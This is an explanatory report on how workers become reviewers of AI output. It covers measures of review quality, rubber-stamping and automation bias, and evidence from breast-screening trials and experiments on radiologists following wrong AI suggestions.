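# How workers' roles change when they become reviewers of AI output

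## What reviewing AI output involves and how it is measured

In many occupations, an AI system now produces the first version of the work and a person checks it. Doctors check software-drafted replies to patients, translators correct machine translations, programmers review AI-generated code, and radiologists compare their own reading of a scan with a computer's. This report calls anyone who checks, corrects, approves or rejects AI output a reviewer, regardless of job title.

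Machinists stopped working the mill by hand and started watching it run a program long ago, when computer-controlled milling machines arrived. Armstrong and Shah (2026) argue in *Humans in the Loop*, an MIT study of more than twenty companies, that generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) is bringing the same shift from doing a task to supervising it into fields such as law and medicine, where this shift is fairly new.

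A doctor who writes a reply to a patient has to read the record and decide what matters, and so sees most of the evidence behind the reply. A reviewer starts with a finished text and has to choose how much of that evidence to check. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits the reviewer's task into conditions that must all hold: the relevant information is available, the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly, and the reviewer has the authority, the skill and a practicable way to step in. Review can therefore fail because the doctor sees the draft but not the lab result it rests on, or because the doctor spots a mistake but has no time to rewrite the draft.

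Workers report that their effort has shifted from creating work towards checking it. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant. Reviewing code was the only one of six tasks with an average rating above "about the same", and it was only slightly above (3.15, where 3 means no change). Among the 88 engineers with matched answers, the balance shifted significantly towards reviewing, testing and debugging, though neither the creating tasks nor the checking tasks changed significantly on their own. These results are based on engineers' impressions, not records of their time, and the later round is more than a year and a half old. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The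 Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, found a similar pattern beyond programming. In 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers, effort shifted towards verifying information and fitting the AI's answers into the work.

The shift from drafting to checking barely shows up in labour-market data. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, cites payroll-linked evidence on 25,000 Danish workers that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours two years into adoption. But a person can go from drafting to checking without any change in hours or pay, so this is weaker evidence against the shift than it looks.

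### Four arrangements

Reviewing jobs differ in what the person sees first and in what happens if the person does nothing.

In the first arrangement, the reviewer edits an AI draft. Examples are the doctor editing a drafted reply and the translator correcting a machine translation, which translators call post-editing. Often there is no explicit approval step. Errors remain when the editor doesn't change them, and the closest equivalent to approval is sending the draft unchanged.

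In the second, the person makes the judgment with an AI suggestion alongside. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that highlights suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed, while a radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the images. The doctor could do the whole job without the software, so it is possible to compare the two.

The third arrangement is a gate, where a person approves or rejects the AI's finished work before it takes effect. One developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of how AI has changed software work, said, "I'm the gatekeeper of my development work". The reviewer doesn't have to repair anything, because rejected work can go back to the AI for another attempt.

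In the fourth arrangement, an auditor reviews a sample of AI decisions, usually after they have taken effect. Gaube and colleagues distinguish "real-time" oversight, in which people correct single outputs before they do harm, from "systemic" oversight, in which people monitor aggregate results over days or weeks, leading to retraining or redesign. An auditor usually finds a wrong decision too late to help the person it affected, so the benefit goes to later cases.

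Real jobs mix these kinds of review. A radiologist can overrule the software on one patient and also report a run of similar mistakes to whoever maintains it. Some people become reviewers without anyone assigning them the role. In the workplace survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described colleagues who passed on AI output without reviewing or editing it, which left the recipient to verify the claims or redo the work. A few had received such material with a note asking them to check it for accuracy, which one compared to "subcontracting the work to ME".

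### Where companies have put reviewers

Armstrong, Shah and their team conducted dozens of interviews between 2023 and 2025 at companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. They also met with representatives of more than fifty organizations. Most of the reviewing roles they describe involve editing drafts.

The hospital network Mass General Brigham tried one AI tool that drafts answers to patients' electronic messages and another that turns a recording of a visit into a medical note. The network had previously experimented with sending recordings to an office abroad, where medical professionals typed up the note and added billing codes for the doctor to review and approve. The second tool takes over the office's part. Doctors were already reviewers under that arrangement, so AI does not always turn a producer into a reviewer.

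At the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, AI drafts sections of approval applications for new drugs from internal documents. Preparing an application once took as long as 12 months after the clinical trial. The industry had cut that to about 6, and the company hoped for 3 to 4. The investment firm MFS wanted AI to draft answers to prospective clients from text the firm had already approved, and an internal team to edit the drafts. At an insurer that Armstrong and Shah call Epsilon, the plan was for field agents to check summaries of manuals instead of searching the manuals themselves. Lawyers moved from searching large sets of documents for similar clauses to reviewing the clauses that software had found, and some customer service staff moved from talking to customers to overseeing a bot's conversations with them.

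Software can inspect factory parts by camera, but some manufacturers in regulated settings may still want a person to inspect the same parts alongside the software. The person is sometimes faster.

How much skill the reviewer needs depends on the material. Armstrong and Shah argue that a novice could not safely use AI to assemble Bristol Myers Squibb's compliance documents, because they could not validate the draft. An experienced doctor, they add, can check a medical note quickly because they know what a proper one looks like. They expect reviewing jobs to vary in quality as widely as jobs supervising machines, which range from well-paid operator jobs in nuclear power to lower-paid machine operator jobs that employers struggle to fill.

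Many of the interviewees were managers rather than the workers whose jobs had changed, the firms were mostly large and established, and several applications were still plans when the interviews began. The study is therefore good evidence that companies design work this way, but weak evidence of what reviewers do day to day. It does not report how many items reviewers checked or how many errors they caught, which we would need to know to judge whether the checking works.

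### Time per item

Review throughput is the number of items a reviewer or team checks in a given time. It matters because AI can multiply the number of drafts without increasing the time available to read them.

If five reviewers can each spend 10 hours a week checking AI output, they have 3,000 minutes in total. That allows 15 minutes per item if the AI produces 200 items a week, but only 5 if it produces 600. To spend 15 minutes on each of the 600 items, the organization would need fifteen reviewers. With five, it can either shorten the check or leave 400 items unread.

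When the time per item drops from 15 minutes to 5, the time spent looking for errors drops by an even larger proportion, because reviewers first have to open the item and find out what it is about. If that takes 3 minutes in both cases, the time left for looking for errors falls from 12 minutes to 2, a sixth of what it was.

Throughput is easy to record, but rewarding it would penalize checking, because someone who sends on the AI's output unread is always the fastest. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test they are designing of how well people work with AI. They record candidates' time but keep it out of the score.

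### What an approval rate leaves out

Organizations can also easily measure the approval rate, which is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer approves. Two other measures describe the quality of the reviewer's decisions. The catch rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of wrong items that the reviewer notices and stops or corrects. A false objection occurs when the reviewer rejects or changes a correct item.

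Suppose the AI produces 1,000 items, of which 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 12 of the 20 and also rejects 10 correct items by mistake. The reviewer has rejected 22 items in total, for an approval rate of 97.8%. A second person who reads nothing and rejects 22 items at random has the same approval rate.

| | Careful reviewer | Random rejection (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Items approved | 978 (97.8%) | 978 (97.8%) |
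| Wrong items caught, of 20 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 2.2% |
| False objections, of 980 correct items | 10 | 21.56 |
| Wrong items let through | 8 | 19.56 |

The approval rates are identical. The random rejecter catches fewer than one error on average, and it catches none in nearly two-thirds of runs.

A manager with only the log of decisions could tell the careful reviewer from the random rejecter by having someone recheck each reviewer's 22 rejections. Of the careful reviewer's, 12 were justified, while hardly any of the random rejecter's would be. Rechecking approvals is much less efficient. The careful reviewer's 978 approvals include 8 errors, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one error on average, compared with two for the random rejecter. Auditing samples of AI decisions is difficult for the same reason when errors are rare.

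The approval rate also depends on the quality of the AI's output. If only 5 items in 1,000 were wrong and the careful reviewer worked as before, catching 60% of errors and objecting to about 1% of correct items, the approval rate would rise to about 98.7%. A rising rate can mean better AI output or less careful reading, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

Nor is the catch rate enough alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Peh and colleagues note that a test which scores only the catches rewards suspicion, and they use signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, to combine the two sides:

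$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the catch rate, $F$ is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. $d'$ measures how well the reviewer tells wrong items from right ones. It is about 2.6 for the careful reviewer and zero for random rejection, where wrong and correct items have the same 2.2% chance of being rejected. A reviewer with only a few errors to find may catch all of them, which makes $d'$ infinite, so Peh and colleagues add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors (5 out of 5 becomes 5.5 out of 6).

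The same theory gives a rule for how readily a reviewer should object. The evidence that an item is wrong should outweigh the evidence that it is right by at least

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{stakes on a correct item}}{\text{stakes on a wrong item}}$$

where the stakes are the value of deciding rightly plus the cost of deciding wrongly. In the example correct items outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If both kinds of item carried equal stakes, a reviewer should object only to something 49 times as likely to appear in a wrong item as in a correct one. If a wrong item mattered 49 times as much, which is plausible for a bleed on a brain scan and less so for a product description, the threshold would fall to 1. So a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be behaving quite sensibly.

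All of these calculations require knowing which items were wrong. In daily work nobody knows this, so Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the items and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

Rubber-stamping means approving items as a formality, without the examination that approval implies. Because the term describes how the reviewer decided, a high approval rate does not prove it. Gaube and colleagues identify productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as one cause. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), requires human involvement in a decision to be active and more than a token gesture. Without "meaningful human involvement", the law treats the decision as solely automated, even if a person approved it.

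Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine when it suggests something, or when it flags nothing, despite evidence to the contrary. A radiologist shows it by accepting a false mark from the software or by dropping a well-founded suspicion because the software marked nothing. Even someone who reads every item carefully can be prone to it.

To measure how much people rely on AI, researchers have to know what each person would have decided alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers ask for the person's own answer, show the AI's, and look only at cases where the two differ, because when they match, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. They then calculate how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right and how often when it is wrong. If people gave no first answer, researchers estimate these rates by comparing them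 with a group that worked without AI.

Both rates matter because a person's accuracy can rise even when their switching bears no relation to whether the AI is right. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. If the person switches to the AI's answer on 60 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20, the acceptance rate is 75% in both cases. The person still goes from 20 correct answers to 65 because the AI was right more often, but always switching would have produced 80. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited by Margondai and colleagues, found the same ordering on average, with people using AI doing better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Most of those experiments used older and often much simpler systems than today's.

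## Breast screening: AI decides how many radiologists read each image

Breast screening produces better evidence about human checking than most reviewing jobs, because many mistakes are eventually discovered. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area on an image is cancer. A cancer that nobody spotted often turns up later, through symptoms or at the next screening. Researchers can therefore estimate what share of cancers a whole screening programme catches, and compare the results with and without AI.

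### Double reading

Most organized screening programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without knowing each other's conclusions. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman is not recalled. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, or consensus discussion, in which two or more radiologists decide together whether to recall her for further tests. German sites hold a discussion whenever at least one reader sees something suspicious, while some British centres arbitrate only disagreements and others arbitrate every proposed recall.

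Radiologists put nearly all of this effort into checking images of healthy women. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that for every 1,000 women who attended screening in Norway in 2024, about 72 cases went to a consensus discussion, the programme recalled 32 women, and 6 had cancer. Radiologists did 2,000 readings, not counting the discussions, to find those 6 cancers. The United Kingdom is also short of radiologists. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the shortfall at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028.

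AI can cut the number of readings by radiologists in three ways. It can send low-risk images to one radiologist instead of two, replace the second radiologist on every image, or remove low-risk images from human reading. The first and third are forms of triage, which means sorting items by estimated risk to decide how much human review each gets.

Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital tested a similar arrangement for eye screening in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*. AI was one of two first readers of each photograph, and disagreements went to arbitration. Triage can also change the order of work without changing how much humans read. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, a clinic for disadvantaged patients used a free AI model to identify high-risk women for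 faster follow-up.

### One radiologist for most images

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

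The radiologists could see the risk score while they read, but they were supposed to turn on the marks showing suspicious spots only at the end. Hernström and colleagues showed the score so that radiologists would be slower to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones, which helps only if the score is right. The radiologists still often overruled the software. They were told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

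Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or 44.2% fewer with AI. These totals appear to include consensus meetings, since each exceeds the number of first and second readings by about two per meeting. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms was similar, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

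Some small cancers would never have harmed anyone, so finding more cancers is not automatically good. Of the 76 extra cancers found in MASAI, 53 were invasive. The other 23 were "in situ", meaning the cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers than the control group.

The MASAI trial's main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, which meant ruling out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, and the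 confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed non-inferiority by a small margin, but not that AI-supported screening is better, because a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

The catch rate, the share of cancers found at screening rather than afterwards, rose significantly, from 73.8% in the control group to 80.5% in the AI group. Screening found 338 of about 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of about 355 in the control group. Based on the interval rates, about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group surfaced afterwards. Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, so it is consistent with only about 11 fewer surfacing afterwards. Random assignment should produce two groups with roughly the same number of cancers, but the AI group had about 65 more. Many of these are probably cancers that ordinary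 screening would have found a round later, and some may be harmless ones that it would never have found. Later screening rounds should help to separate the two.

### AI in place of the second radiologist

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. None of the three readers could see the others' conclusions, and a suspicious reading from any of them sent the case to a consensus discussion. Because nearly every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what would have happened with each combination of readers.

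One radiologist plus AI detected 261 cancers, 4% more than the 250 detected by two radiologists. But the number of cases for discussion rose 21%, from 4,104 to 4,972, because AI and radiologists tend to flag different images. The discussions ruled out enough false alarms that recalls still fell by 4%.

Additional arbitration offsets part of the saved work. For every 100,000 women, the hospital would save 100,000 readings but hold 1,562 more discussions. If a discussion takes five times as long as a reading, a case Dembrower and colleagues consider, total work (including the discussions that double reading already requires) falls by about 39% rather than 50%.

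With AI as the only first reader and radiologists still discussing every case it flagged, screening would have detected 246 cancers, with 47% fewer recalls. The study can't show how many interval cancers would have followed each combination of readers, because all the women went through the same combined process.

Warren and colleagues looked more closely at arbitration. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system, and had 22 readers arbitrate the resulting cases in pairs. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, with a rise of 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. They estimate that reading time would fall by 40%, again assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. They had excluded 8.7% of the original 50,000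 women because the software could not handle their images, for instance because of breast implants. Two people would still have to read those images, so the reduction in the number of readings was 46% with these women included.

Arbitration removed many false alarms, but it also removed much of the AI's gain in flagging cancers. Before arbitration, one reader plus AI flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings. After arbitration the figure was 8.8%, not far above the 5.9% for two human readers. The arbitrators had some reason to overrule the AI. They rejected 93 correct AI recalls, but in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location, the software had not marked it correctly.

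### A prompt after the radiologist has decided

In PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites, two radiologists still read each examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women, 260,739 of whom had at least one radiologist using AI. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these examinations without help. If the radiologist called one normal, the software displayed an alert and the suspicious location, and the radiologist had to change the assessment or reject the alert.

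The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or roughly one diagnosis for every eleven alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That claim may be too strong, since every image also had another reader who might have flagged it. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were missed cancers rather than false alarms.

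Overall, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (6.7 per 1,000 compared with 5.7) and recalls were about the same. This is weaker evidence than MASAI's, because radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it to read the images it had tagged normal, then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the old viewer had better zoom. This skewed the AI group towards easier images with fewer cancers. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the reported benefit depends on the statistical correction, although the benefit remained under several alternative methods. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

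Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

### Images that no radiologist reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this option. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarizes the results. Each of the 31,301 women had her examination assessed both by ordinary double reading and by a method that used AI. In the AI method, Transpara labelled examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The ordinary double reading meant that no woman depended on the software alone.

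Readings fell 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768, while detected cancers rose 15.2%, from 198 to 228. The share of women recalled also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. This relative increase of 14.8% failed the trial's non-inferiority test, which allowed a relative difference of 5%. The increases in cancers and recalls came from ordinary mammograms. For tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image of the breast, detection and recall rates stayed about the same while readings fell 65.5%.

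The AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, and missed 24 that double reading found. Of those 24, 11 were in images that no radiologist would have read, and 13 were in images that radiologists did read. In its statement *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares the 11 with the 54. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, which still favours AI.

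The table gives results per 1,000 women, with the figure for ordinary double reading first and the figure with AI second.

| Study | Role of AI | Readings | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One reader for most images | 2,075 → 1,155 | 19.4 → 20.9 | 5.0 → 6.4 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one reader | 2,000 → 1,000 | 29.3 → 28.0 | 4.5 → 4.7 |
| PRAIM | Normal tag and safety net | 2,000 → 2,000 | 38.3 → 37.4 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
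| Córdoba | No reader for low-risk images | 2,000 → 727 | 48 → 55 | 6.3 → 7.3 |

These figures don't show how the arrangements rank, because the studies used three different AI systems and the Spanish programme recalled more than twice as many women as the MASAI sites even without AI.

### Fewer readings, harder images

Removing 60% of readings saves less than 60% of the reading time, because the images AI removes are quicker to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no label, and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. Average times were longer, at 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for all others. In the AI group, 59% of examinations were tagged normal, but by these averages they took up only about 46% of the reading time. The tag probably made radiologists read faster, so that share might have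 been larger without it.

It is unclear whether AI speeds up the readings that remain. In the experiment *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the average time for a double reading fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI support, but radiologists also caught fewer cancers. In an earlier study that the paper cites, times rose with AI from 63 seconds to 72.

After AI filters out the images it classifies as normal, cancer is far more common among the rest. In PRAIM's AI group, doctors found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, or about one in 7,700, compared with one in 64 among the others. A radiologist who read only the untagged examinations would see cancer more than twice as often as one who read them all, for whom the rate is one in 155. In Córdoba, the rate rose from one in 124 to one in 47. Radiologists should therefore need less suspicion to recall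 a woman, and one who keeps the habits of ordinary screening will be too slow to do so.

AI saves a smaller share of radiologists' total working time than of their reading time. Hovda and colleagues estimate that reading mammograms takes up 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers would free about 4.5%. They allow one minute for a reading and an hour for assessing a recalled woman, so each extra recall uses up the time saved on 60 readings. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than AI had saved. No trial here found an increase that large, but by the same estimates, the extra recalls in Córdoba, about 7 per 1,000 women, would use up a third of the time saved on reading.

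### What clinics use in 2026

Ordinary double reading is still routine in Norway, where Hovda and colleagues treat AI as a future option, and standard in the British programme, according to Warren and colleagues. Recent British work with AI has mostly been trials. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system at 12 British sites that did not affect patients' care. The researchers had to readjust the system's threshold for flagging images. In the GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI worked live as an additional reader. More cancers were detected, but workload rose by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

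According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, AI-assisted reading in the Danish programme cut readers' workload by 33.5%, while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and recalls fell by about a fifth. In Germany, the PRAIM sites used a commercial AI product in everyday screening, and two radiologists still read each image. None of these studies reports how many clinics use each arrangement.

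Leaving low-risk images unread is still experimental, at least with Transpara, the software from the Córdoba trial. Its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, stated in March 2026 that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers this use, and that doctors should not base decisions about patients solely on its analysis. Hovda and colleagues write that AI can replace at most one of the two readers under current European guidelines and the EU's AI Act, which, as they understand it, requires human oversight. They add that the Act's notion of oversight still needs to be defined, and that the definition might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

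## What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

The screening trials measured how well radiologists and AI did together. Cancers that the software misses are rare in ordinary screening, so it is hard to tell from these trials how radiologists react to its mistakes. Researchers have therefore run experiments with many wrong suggestions, which they either invented or produced by choosing images that real software got wrong.

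### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings on breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
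|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI's suggestion when it was too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

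As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the radiologists in this experiment believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but no AI was involved. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice labelled as AI output. It can't show how often a real product gives such bad advice or whether its mistakes would be as believable. The 30% error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

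Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone. Some of the 80% accuracy was probably due to the correct suggestions, and some of the 12 images may have been difficult anyway. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers compares bad advice with good advice, so it is larger than the harm from bad advice compared with none. A wrong category is also less serious than a missed cancer, since it doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Even so, the 37-point gap among the most experienced radiologists is hard to explain by these problems alone.

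Other experiments suggest that experience helps people ignore false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, readers looked at brain scans on which AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists on written case descriptions rather than images. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, early-stage trainees' accuracy in choosing the next step fell from 77% to 45%, while advanced trainees stayed at about 90%.

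### When the AI marks nothing

Experience seems to protect less well against an AI that misses a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone, then read the same images six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software. The software's errors were real this time, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many of them. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women.

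The median share of the 14 missed cancers that readers found fell from 71% (10 cancers) without AI to 39% (5 or 6) with it. For the 14 false alarms, readers did better with AI, clearing 39% of the women compared with 21% without it.

A false mark can help a reader clear a healthy woman. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did with AI. The software displayed any region scoring at least 10, so the low scores may have reassured readers.

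With AI, readers were thus less inclined to recall women, both when the software had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. Some of the drop from 71% to 39% may reflect this general shift rather than trust in the software when it flagged nothing on a particular image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar shift with software from the same company. After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists withdrew 168 suspicions and added 6. They were right to withdraw 111, but in the other 57 cases the woman had cancer.

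Taib and colleagues also tracked readers' eyes. When the software had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On the false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that correct AI output did not change either measure. The researchers interpret the gaze data as a sign that readers put less effort into searching.

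That interpretation is plausible, but the gaze measures changed by only about 6% and 4%, while the share of missed cancers that readers found fell by nearly half. Readers may have looked straight at many of these cancers and judged them harmless. The averages can't distinguish this from a failure to look. Every reader also did the AI round second, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of seeing the images again.

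In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists were more accurate when they used AI. They also spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This makes the search more efficient when the AI has marked the right place, but leaves less time to find a cancer elsewhere.

Taib and colleagues suggest that companies should concentrate on reducing missed cancers rather than false alarms, which readers can dismiss. They add that the number of marks should not increase. These aims conflict, since the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to mark more regions. Reading takes longer with more marks. The median time was 25 seconds with none and 34 seconds with four or more. Extra marks may also make the correct one harder to notice. In the London arbitration study by Warren and colleagues,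 when the AI correctly recalled a woman with cancer but the arbitrators did not, her images had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

### Heatmaps

Some developers try to help radiologists check the software by showing which parts of an image most influenced its output, usually as a coloured heatmap. Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested this with six radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with its recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers had moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

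Radiologists who saw an altered, incorrect AI recommendation before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). With heatmaps, they followed it in 32 of 180 (17.8%). The rate fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20%, but the most experienced still followed about one wrong recommendation in six.

In the other half of the altered cases, radiologists answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. They switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them, so deciding first gave little protection. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found more benefit from a similar order in a laboratory search task, where people who searched the image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers. Perhaps deciding first makes people search the whole image but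 doesn't stop them from changing their minds.

Heatmaps may help less in practice. The radiologists had already seen the images twice before they used the heatmaps. Heatmaps reduced the odds of following a wrong recommendation by 62% in the raw counts, but by only 44% in the researchers' adjusted estimate.

The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps seem more useful than they would be in practice. If they changed only the recommendation, the heatmap still showed what the real software had responded to, and an attentive radiologist could notice the mismatch. When real software mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, the heatmap is likely to highlight that shadow. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment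 more convincing. Few researchers have tested such explanations on people who read mammograms, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*.

### When the wrong opinion comes from AI instead of a colleague

Radiologists also follow wrong opinions from other people, so it matters whether they follow AI's mistakes more often. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this in Strasbourg with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or an AI program read each mammogram first. Unlike in ordinary double reading, a second reader, always a radiologist, then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. The researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was a radiologist or the AI, and whether to tell the second reader which it was.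 The marks looked the same in both cases.

After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, second readers had about twice the odds of making a correct final decision when that reading came from AI rather than a colleague (odds ratio 2.14). For example, if the odds doubled, a reader who corrects a colleague's mistakes half the time would correct an AI's mistakes two-thirds of the time. Most of the advantage came from rejecting the AI's false alarms.

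Telling second readers whether an AI or a person had made the first reading raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These seem to be percentages of all readings, not just the wrong ones, because second readers corrected nearly half of the wrong first readings overall (213 of 446). Both percentages combine AI and human first readings, so they don't show that a warning about AI in particular makes people more careful.

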